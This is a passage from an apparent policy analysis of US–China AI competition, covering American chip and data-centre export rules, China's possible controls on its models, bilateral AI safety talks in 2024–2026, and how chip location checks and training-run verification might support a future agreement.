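12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips.

This is low for a rule that BIS justifies mainly by the danger of Chinese companies training advanced models. At 40% of their top speed, 750 of the chips would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in the abandoned control on weights. The rule therefore also covers companies that rent chips to adapt existing models or run them for customers.

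Data centres that share resources over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a cluster between two connected buildings. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but it would work much better for answering users' questions, which each machine can do separately.

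The licensing duty also applies after the chips are sold. If an operator buys them for European customers and later rents too many to a Chinese customer, whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The usual allowance for foreign products with little American content does not apply. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, or face future export restrictions. BIS decides case by case.

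Exporters, operators and foreign chip factories must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Factories also lose some of the ways they could show that a chip they make for a foreign designer is not a restricted AI chip. BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are made.

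Recommender systems for online shops and social media are exempt too. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, could therefore rent a large cluster to recommend videos, but the cluster's operator would need a licence before ByteDance could use it to train a chatbot. Both jobs run on the same chips, so the operator would have to know what its customer's software is doing, which customers usually don't want to reveal.

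Even so, this rule is easier to enforce than a control on weights. A data centre is hard to hide, and its owner will want more Nvidia chips in a year or two, so BIS can punish a dishonest owner by blocking the sale. The rule is weakest against Chinese customers that use companies registered elsewhere to conceal their identity.

### What China has adopted and what it has discussed

China controlled the export of an AI algorithm more than four years before the United States added model weights to its export control list. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later, on 28 August, China revised its catalogue of restricted technologies for the first time since 2008 and added technology for recommending content to individual users. ByteDance then needed a licence from the Chinese government to sell its algorithm to an American buyer.

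China's control worked. When a joint venture took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, ByteDance licensed the algorithm to the venture instead of selling it. China had a chokepoint because the algorithm was secret, one company owned it, and the buyers wanted that particular algorithm.

The catalogue entry was retaliation, or at least self-defence, but hardly imitation, because it gave Beijing the power to block a sale that Washington was trying to force.

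China's later actions are a mixture of published rules, decisions in single cases and reports that the government has not confirmed:

| Subject | What China did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Export licence under the technology catalogue, 2020 | Adopted |
| Public AI services | Security assessment and filing before launch, 2023 | Adopted |
| Data | Security assessment before companies send "important data" abroad | Adopted |
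| Training data and chip designs | Possible controls, July 2026 | Reported plan |
| Sales of AI companies | Ministry of Commerce review of Meta's purchase of Manus from January 2026, then an order to undo it in April | Decision in one case |
| Researchers' travel | Advice to leading AI researchers to avoid the United States, 2025; exit ban on Manus's founders, 2026 | Reported, no published rule |
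| Advanced models, open and closed | Talks on limiting foreign access, June–July 2026 | Reported plan |

The Chinese founders of Manus, which makes AI agents, had moved the company to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it, so the case showed other founders that moving a company abroad might not free it from Beijing's control.

The talks on advanced models are the closest thing to a response to the Anthropic order. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, and also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. According to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*, the Ministry of Commerce ran the meetings, which covered some unreleased models. Park describes a possible scheme in which developers would file a notice for basic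 open-source tools and undergo a security review for more advanced technology, while the government could keep the most sensitive models in China. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, adds that controls could also cover training data and chip designs.

None of this was law. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* found only reported meetings and an unofficial proposal by a group of legal scholars. Ten days after the first reports, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source, which many people took as a decision against restrictions. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is more cautious because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, and Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance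 them here.

### Open models as another kind of response

Chinese companies had meanwhile been making their models widely available abroad. Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and charge much less than American companies for the use of their best products, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

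Chinese labs that release open-weight models are making technology available, so they are not imitating American controls, which withhold it. If they copied anything, it was Meta, which pioneered open weights among large American companies. The releases also aren't retaliation in the usual sense. Cheap Chinese models take customers from American labs, but Alibaba would have reasons to want those customers even without American chip restrictions.

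Open release suits a company that is short of chips. A lab that serves its model from its own data centres needs more computing power for each new customer. If it publishes the weights, customers supply the computing power themselves. Outside developers also improve the model without being paid. Software that Chinese engineers can download and change is also safer for China, because no foreign government can switch it off.

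Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, examined whether activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was connected to American policy. They counted "forks" of projects related to language models, which are copies that programmers make to work on. Around major American policy events, weekly forks by Chinese developers rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American developers. The gap was widest around export controls on computing power. After the 2022 chip controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less computing.

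An increase of 0.143 is one extra fork per project every seven weeks, and a fork takes a few clicks. The comparison with American developers removes only what affected both groups equally. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so new language models gave Chinese developers a stronger reason to look for open ones, regardless of the chip controls. Jin and colleagues describe an association, and they note that both governments supported open-source AI before the chip controls. American restrictions probably strengthened a strategy that China already had.

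A drawback of the strategy for Beijing is that the government can't use a model as leverage once a lab publishes it, because nobody can recall it.

American pressure can also make open models more attractive to others. Four days after the Anthropic order, Gordon (2026) suggested in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the order could give Chinese labs a big boost. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

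### What a Chinese mirror would need

A Chinese version of the control on weights would require a licence to publish advanced weights or send them abroad. China has some leverage. American companies increasingly use Chinese open models because they are cheap and about as good as American ones, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). But users would keep the models they had already downloaded, so the harm would grow slowly as those models fell behind newer ones. Start-ups and poorer countries would suffer most, along with the Chinese labs that want their business.

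A Chinese ban on exporting models would also be a strange way to retaliate against Washington, because it would help keep Chinese models out of the United States. Axios reports that parts of the Trump administration have tried to do the same, and that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List.

China could copy the Anthropic order in a day by sending a letter to a lab such as Z.ai, or just phoning it, and telling it to stop serving foreigners from its own computers. This would give China little leverage, because most customers could switch to an American service or download an open model. China would have much more leverage over countries that the United States had also cut off, or if Chinese models took a clear lead.

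The November rule, which Beijing has so far answered only with a threat, would be the hardest to copy directly. It depends on foreign data centres needing American chips, and few of them use Chinese ones, so China would have to attach the condition to something else. Data centres need transformers, backup batteries and optical fibre, all of which can contain Chinese minerals. China could use its rules on goods made abroad to forbid such equipment in data centres that serve certain American companies. Operators in Malaysia and Singapore that already have to screen out Chinese customers under American rules would then have to screen out those American companies as well.

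### Did the American precedent matter?

Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, writes that Chinese limits on foreign access would mirror recent moves in Washington. The timing supports this, as the Chinese talks and the Anthropic order both date from June 2026. The American precedent also makes Chinese limits easier to defend diplomatically, because Washington can hardly object in principle to a Chinese licence for model access after requiring one from Canadians. Companies in third countries can rely less on foreign models as more governments treat online access as an export.

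There is a good case that China would act anyway. It restricted an algorithm in 2020, when there was no American model control to copy. Compliance Week points out that China has had a review process for new AI services since 2023 and would need only a few additions to cover exports, whereas Washington set up its own process within a month. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who expect a change because Chinese models are catching up with the best American ones. A government also has a reason to intervene, whatever other governments do, if it sees that a domestic company is about to publish a tool for breaking into the country's power grid.

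Both governments may have reacted to the same thing. The Straits Times says that concern about American models like Mythos strengthened Chinese efforts to protect domestic AI. That concern could have been about what Mythos can do, which would be a common cause, or about the American decision to withhold it, which would mean the American precedent mattered.

The date of the first Chinese meeting would help show whether the 12 June order inspired the talks. Press reports on 7 July said the talks had gone on for about a month, which puts their start within days of the order, either before or after it. If officials were circulating drafts in May, the order can't have inspired them. The wording of any eventual rule would also help. A licence that depended on the user's nationality and treated online access as an export would resemble American controls, while a system of filings and security reviews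 would look like an extension of China's own rules.

The best test of the American precedent's influence would be how Beijing treats a Chinese model with Mythos-like abilities. Kimi K3 lacked those abilities. When the British and American government testing institutes gave it 41 recent vulnerabilities to exploit, it achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none, while the best closed models averaged about 20. Moonshot planned to publish its weights within weeks of the reported talks, which fits the view that Beijing is waiting for more dangerous models. The precedent probably mattered little if Beijing blocks the first Chinese model that matches Mythos while Washington is restricting nothing comparable, but it probably mattered a lot if Beijing restricts weaker models soon after another American order.

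## What input controls do to cooperation on AI safety

The American order against Anthropic and the Chinese talks on limiting access to models both reflected worry about what the newest systems can do. Criminals and terrorists could misuse either country's models, so each government has some interest in how the other tests and guards its models. Controls on AI inputs could hinder cooperation on safety by souring diplomatic talks and by making both governments distrust the hardware that inspectors might need to check an agreement.

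### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them near San Francisco. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, with the technology ministries in supporting roles.

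Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States brought technical experts to a meeting with China to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Afterwards, China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, and the United States said it had raised China's misuse of AI. The meeting produced no joint statement or project.

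The chip controls therefore took up part of the agenda, but they don't fully explain why the talks failed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, put much of the blame on the mismatch between the delegations. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing also saw the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had with climate talks. Diplomats sent for that purpose would probably have raised other grievances even without the chip controls.

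In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this result. MacCarthy and Schonander think each government would have kept humans in control anyway, and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so. If they are right, the statement is weak evidence about harder bargains, because neither side gave anything up. However, neither government withdrew the statement when BIS widened American chip controls about two weeks later.

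### The dialogue of 2026

Official talks on AI then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry said the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said its purpose was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists, and said he expected talks within four to eight weeks. Trump was less keen, saying in an interview after the visit that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to propose them to a competitor.

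The talks took about four months. During that time Washington expanded its Pentagon blacklist, China listed American firms in return, and the Commerce Department briefly barred all foreigners from Anthropic's best models. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?") that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. Chinese officials responded to the accusation and still came to the talks.

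Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York on 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes MOFCOM as calling this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. So the dialogue has taken place at least once, during trade talks and led by trade negotiators.

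Six days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

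Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would qualify for the incident channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Huxiu describes an unresolved disagreement over who decides that something is a serious threat to national security. A channel that either side can open on its own judgement might still be useful, but it doesn't require either side to report anything embarrassing.

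Huxiu also recounts a CNN report, published two days before the New York talks, about the kind of incident such a channel might cover. During the war with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it misidentified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. American forces had started an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the new channel.

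It is unclear whether the dialogue met again in November. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that on 8 October a Foreign Ministry spokesperson wouldn't give a date and told a journalist to ask the department in charge. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. Two weeks later, after the summit, a caption in Gilad Abiri's commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next session as due in November. Neither Bessent's account of Shenzhen nor China's mentions a session there.

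### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS published its rule on chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. In an interview the next day, Bessent called an agreement on military AI one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it:

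- humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes;
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions";
- nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

The first would affect almost every military use of AI. The last would restrict very little, because a general could satisfy it by ordering an operation, even if software then picked every target.

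Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military AI. This is compatible with Bessent's account but falls well short of confirming it. In 2024, by contrast, the two countries' leaders both affirmed the same statement about nuclear weapons.

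Xi called for cooperation on safety despite the new chip rule and a supply chain agreement on AI that the United States had just signed with nine other countries. Asked about the supply chain agreement on 16 November, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson criticised "closed and exclusive" groups but said the two governments were still in contact about the summit, China News Service reported. Trump may have been the larger obstacle to an ambitious agreement. He warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

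### Disputes that stopped talks and disputes that did not

Technology restrictions have often come close to AI talks without stopping them:

| Talks | Restriction or accusation nearby | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi near San Francisco, November 2023 | Wider US chip controls, a month earlier | Agreement to hold talks on AI |
| Geneva, May 2024 | US tariff increases on Chinese chips and electric cars, the same day | Talks held, nothing agreed |
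| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | Wider US chip controls, about two weeks later | Statement on nuclear weapons stood |
| New York, September 2026 | US accusations of distillation, 12 days earlier | First AI exchange under the trade talks |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | US rule on overseas data centres, three days earlier | Summit held, no joint text on AI |

China has suspended other talks with the United States, usually over Taiwan. In August 2022, days after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, China cancelled or suspended several military dialogues, cooperation on law enforcement and talks on climate change. Climate talks resumed within months, but most military talks did not resume until after the San Francisco meeting in November 2023. In July 2024 China halted talks on nuclear arms control after a single round and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

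In Lima, Xi agreed with Biden on a sentence about nuclear weapons, even though Chinese officials had halted talks on those weapons four months earlier and were still refusing to resume them. A summit statement is therefore poor evidence that working-level talks are going well.

Sanctions blocked talks in at least one case. In 2023 China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, declined to meet the US defence secretary in Singapore, and Beijing pointed to American sanctions on Li over purchases of Russian arms. Restricting the person who is supposed to talk seems more disruptive than restricting a whole industry. The same could happen in AI. In March 2025 BIS put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, a year after the academy hosted Chinese and Western scientists for a meeting on AI safety. The listing doesn't forbid such meetings, but an American partner would need a licence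 to send the academy controlled software or technology.

Beijing may have kept the AI talks going despite the chip controls for several reasons. It may care more about Taiwan than about chips. It may also want to keep a forum where it can complain about the controls. And suspending the talks would have been weak retaliation in 2025, when the Trump administration had little interest in them.

The 2026 arrangement may be easier to break because the AI dialogue now runs through the trade consultation mechanism, where the same officials negotiate tariffs, soybeans and AI safety. This gives the dialogue political weight that the Geneva talks lacked, but also exposes it to trade disputes. If the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, the officials responsible for warning each other about AI incidents will also be managing the trade war.

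A hotline may also go unanswered. Kimmel, a former US diplomat now at the research group GovAI, recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident the US defence secretary tried to call China's defence minister on a line set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before a crisis. If they are right, the main harm from input controls might be fewer routine meetings, which would attract much less notice than a suspension of talks.

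### Does an American lead make AI safer?

In the debate that followed the Beijing summit, summarised by the Taiwan-based magazine Domino Theory, supporters of tight controls argued that they help safety even if they annoy China. Anthropic argued in a policy memo that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, wants tighter controls alongside narrow safety talks. On this view, a larger lead would let the United States choose the rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. Bessent made a similar point about bargaining power, saying the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were far ahead.

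Anthropic's argument depends on what companies do with a lead. Suppose the best American lab is six months ahead of the best Chinese one. It could spend three of those months on testing and still be first. But if another American lab is only one month behind, the first lab can spare only one month, and chip controls on China don't change that. American companies can use their full lead over China for safety only if they agree to do so or their government makes them. Anthropic also competes with Chinese labs and would gain customers from tighter controls, so its argument deserves close examination, though it could still be right.

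The size of the lead is also hard to judge. Huxiu cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, in which people comparing anonymous answers gave the best American model a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. That 39-point gap means users would prefer the American model about 55% of the time. The gap is wider in tests of dangerous abilities, where Kimi K3 managed none of the serious break-ins that the best closed models achieved. These tests are more relevant to safety policy, and they suggest that American labs did have some time in the summer of 2026.

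Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, objects that Anthropic's memo does not explain how safety talks could continue under the tighter restrictions it recommends. He also criticises the memo's description of China. If American policy treats Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes, Chinese engineers and officials will have little reason to talk frankly about their models' faults.

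So far, events fit McGuire's view better than the strongest form of Triolo's, because China kept attending. But attendance is a low standard, and Triolo worries about technical candour. There is no public sign that either government has told the other anything sensitive. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by AI Safety China, describes a similar problem, in which both countries may become less secure the harder each pursues security through technological advantage. Cai supports exchanges on testing and incidents, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. That seems to rule out McGuire's plan to write the rules first and have China adopt them later.

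### Trading chips for safety

The United States could offer China chips in exchange for safety commitments. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider such a trade. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that Washington should be willing to compromise on them because they failed to stop China from building powerful AI. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal. So do MacCarthy and Schonander, who want to keep export controls out of the safety talks and don't want the talks to become a negotiation. Under their proposal, each side would explain how it tests its own models and adopt whatever it found useful, without waiting for the other to do the same. This follows the "parallel" approach of Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment.

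The main difficulty with Mallaby's trade is that chips are visible and safety is not. China can count the processors it receives, and the United States can't take them back. American officials would find it much harder to tell whether a Chinese lab had really held back a dangerous model. The repeated game that described retaliation also shows how much this matters. Suppose China gains g = 10 from secretly breaking its commitment once. If the United States finds out, it stops supplying chips worth c = 4 to China in every later period. With a patience of δ = 0.8, China would lose 16, as in the original game. If cheating were always discovered, it would keep its word. If the chance of discovery is p, it keeps its word only when

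16p ≥ 10,

so p must be at least 62.5%. The numbers are invented, but the general point holds. A larger supply of chips allows for weaker verification, and a deal with no verification gives China no reason to comply beyond its own interest in safety.

China would also have doubts. After Washington's reversals on the H20 chip, Beijing could expect that the United States might change its mind about a multi-year promise to supply chips. The terms of a trade have also become harder to agree on. The United States has since permitted sales of the H200 without asking for any safety commitment, and Beijing held back most of the purchases, so a trade would now have to involve better chips. But Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy, and credited Trump with a "very firm line" on this.

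Wanting relief from controls may still give China a reason to attend talks. McGuire suspects that Beijing treats the American wish for dialogue as a chance to extract concessions. If that is right, a firm refusal to discuss chips would test how much China values safety talks for their own sake. The September round was a partial test. According to Huxiu, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not on the agenda, and China still took part. But the meetings also covered tariffs, which gave He Lifeng other reasons to attend.

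### Kimmel's poll

Kimmel polled 13 people in 2026 about what the dialogue could achieve. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China. The other six work on AI safety and attend unofficial meetings between experts, known as Track II dialogues. Each rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, first for the chance of real progress and then for importance.

Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials gave a better than even chance to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The safety specialists were more optimistic about nearly everything. The leading topics on the two scores combined were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

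The sample is so small that if one of the seven officials had changed a rating by two points, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, so they may share Kimmel's outlook, and none of the officials had negotiated for China. The two groups also differ in more than their experience with Beijing. People who work on AI safety probably chose the field because they think progress is possible, while some officials may be generalising from failures that had little to do with AI. Kimmel did not ask whether chip controls make progress less likely, so the poll can't settle the argument between McGuire and Triolo.

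It helps to separate topics by how much trust they need. Two governments can discuss how a terrorist might misuse a chatbot without revealing much about their own best models. Singer recommends starting with methods of testing for extreme risks, while withholding specialist biological data and the prompts that get models to disclose dangerous information. Talks like these don't require inspectors or special chips, so chip controls should harm them the least, and they are the kind that most of these writers recommend.

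Plan A, a proposal for a binding limit on AI development, would have China and the United States declare their computing power and pause training by 2029. Kimmel doubts that China would accept the openness this requires, and compares the situation with nuclear weapons, where Beijing appears to be building up to parity before it will negotiate. A 2015 pledge shows why openness matters. Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping its companies, but neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last.

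### How a chip location check works

The simplest hardware check tells an exporter roughly where a chip is. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, and works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, which the chip can use to sign messages.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
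4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. A reply after t milliseconds therefore puts the chip within

d = 300t/2 = 150t kilometres

of the server. Suppose an exporter sold a chip to a data centre in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a signed reply in 3 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 450 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not have answered in less than about 17 milliseconds. In practice it would need longer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light.

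A smuggler can't make a chip's reply arrive sooner, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because the smuggler or a congested network could have delayed it. Putting an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in Shenzhen wouldn't work, because the computer doesn't have the chip's key and would have to forward the question, which would delay the reply. The smuggler would need to extract the key or keep the chip offline. If a chip doesn't reply, the exporter can't tell whether it has been smuggled, has broken down or is in a building with no internet connection, so somebody would have to go and look.

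The method has a bigger gap as a way to enforce American policy, because it shows where a chip is but not who is using it. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia pass the check, even though BIS tried to stop such rentals with its November 2026 rule.

### How location checks became a backdoor dispute

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, also wanted to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper licence. On 23 July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks.

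Eight days later China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged risks of "backdoors", or hidden ways into a system, in the H20. The agency cited the American lawmakers' demand for tracking, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. It then argued publicly against building tracking or a remote off switch into chips, so the Chinese complaint put it on the same side as Beijing against some members of Congress.

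The accusation confused a location check with an off switch. A location check of the kind described above gives the server a signature and a time but no access to the data on the chip, while an off switch lets an outsider stop the owner's work. But the Chinese concern had some basis, because a location check does little for enforcement unless there is a consequence for chips that fail it, and Foster had proposed one. A supplier that can add a location check through a software update can presumably add other functions the same way.

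The concern probably influenced China's decisions less than the wish to support Chinese chipmakers did. The American proposals may mainly have given officials a respectable reason to do what they already wanted. Even then, the proposals harmed safety policy by associating location checks with American enforcement before anyone had tried to use such checks in an agreement.

Later events gave China better grounds for suspicion. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The devices were separate from the chips, but that might not reassure a Chinese buyer. And since the order to Anthropic in June 2026, an American company can't honestly promise that its government will never order it to disable a foreign customer's product, though it can still honestly say that it has no plan to do so.

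### Why an AI agreement might need the same hardware

Suppose the two governments agreed to limit the size of training runs. Each would want to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and what they were being used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance. Each chip occasionally stores a short digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer keeps a record of the training run. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check that the recorded run would produce those fingerprints.

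The sample can be small. If a developer uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden run and inspectors read the logs of n chips chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one involved is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With 300 chips this comes to 95%, whether the developer has 100,000 chips or a million. But the calculation holds only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips to choose from. If the developer runs the forbidden training on 20,000 chips in a building the inspectors don't know about, they will find nothing, no matter how many other chips they read. Location checks and records of who bought what help keep the list accurate.

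Export controls make exporters record their customers, and the November rule forces data centre operators to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Such records would be a good start for a list of chips outside China. Inside China, the controls probably make chips harder to list. They encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are the least likely to appear on any list. They also push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. A verification scheme that relied on keys in American chips would miss all of those, and its coverage would get worse each year.

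Because the American November rule exempts recommender systems, a data centre operator has to learn what kind of work its customer is doing, preferably without seeing the customer's data. Inspectors under a safety agreement would have the same problem and need some of the same tools. If American companies develop a good solution to enforce the rule, it could be technically suitable for an agreement but unacceptable to China because it is American.

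### Could the two sides design the checks together?

Joint design of verification methods worked at least once in nuclear arms control. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests, but they did not ratify it, partly because Americans doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The two countries agreed on the methods two years later, and the treaty came into force.

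Another, less successful attempt ran from 1996 to 2002, when the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to confirm that a container held plutonium from weapons without revealing secrets about the weapon's design. The engineers made good progress, but the governments never used the system. Developing such technology together doesn't help if neither government wants the agreement it is meant to support.

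The United States and China could take several steps to reduce suspicion of backdoors in AI chips. Both could run the servers that send the questions, with each country's data centres answering the other's questions. They could publish the software so that each side's experts could read it. They could also put the checking equipment in a separate box attached to the data centre's network, so that nobody had to trust a secret inside an Nvidia or Huawei processor. Using a technique from arms control, the host country could pick some boxes at random from a batch to take apart and install others, so that the supplier had no chance to treat the installed ones differently.

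A separate box would be much easier to inspect than a processor. An H200 has 80 billion transistors, and no laboratory could rule out hidden functions in all of them. But a box outside the chip could collect less information. It might measure how much data moves between machines, which helps to distinguish a large training run from answering users' questions, but it couldn't easily read fingerprints of the weights. Whoever owns the building could also tamper with the box or route traffic around it, so inspectors would have to visit. China already restricts foreign export control inspections, and American labs would be just as reluctant to let Chinese officials near their servers.

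Joint design could therefore deal with much of the fear that a check secretly serves another purpose, but it can't remove the fear of how the other side will use the results. A list of Chinese data centres would help BIS find smuggled chips, and it would also help anyone planning to sabotage the centres. China would probably want Washington to promise not to use information from a safety agreement to enforce export controls. American officials would find that promise hard to make, and harder to keep if inspectors came across a hall full of smuggled processors.

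A small experiment would be more realistic than a working system. Engineers from both countries could test a location check or a network box on a few dozen older chips in a neutral country, with no enforcement. That would go further than MacCarthy and Schonander recommend for the first talks, and it would need licences from both governments. Turning a successful test into something that could cover a large data centre would take years, so governments that might want an agreement around 2030 would need to begin well before deciding to sign one.
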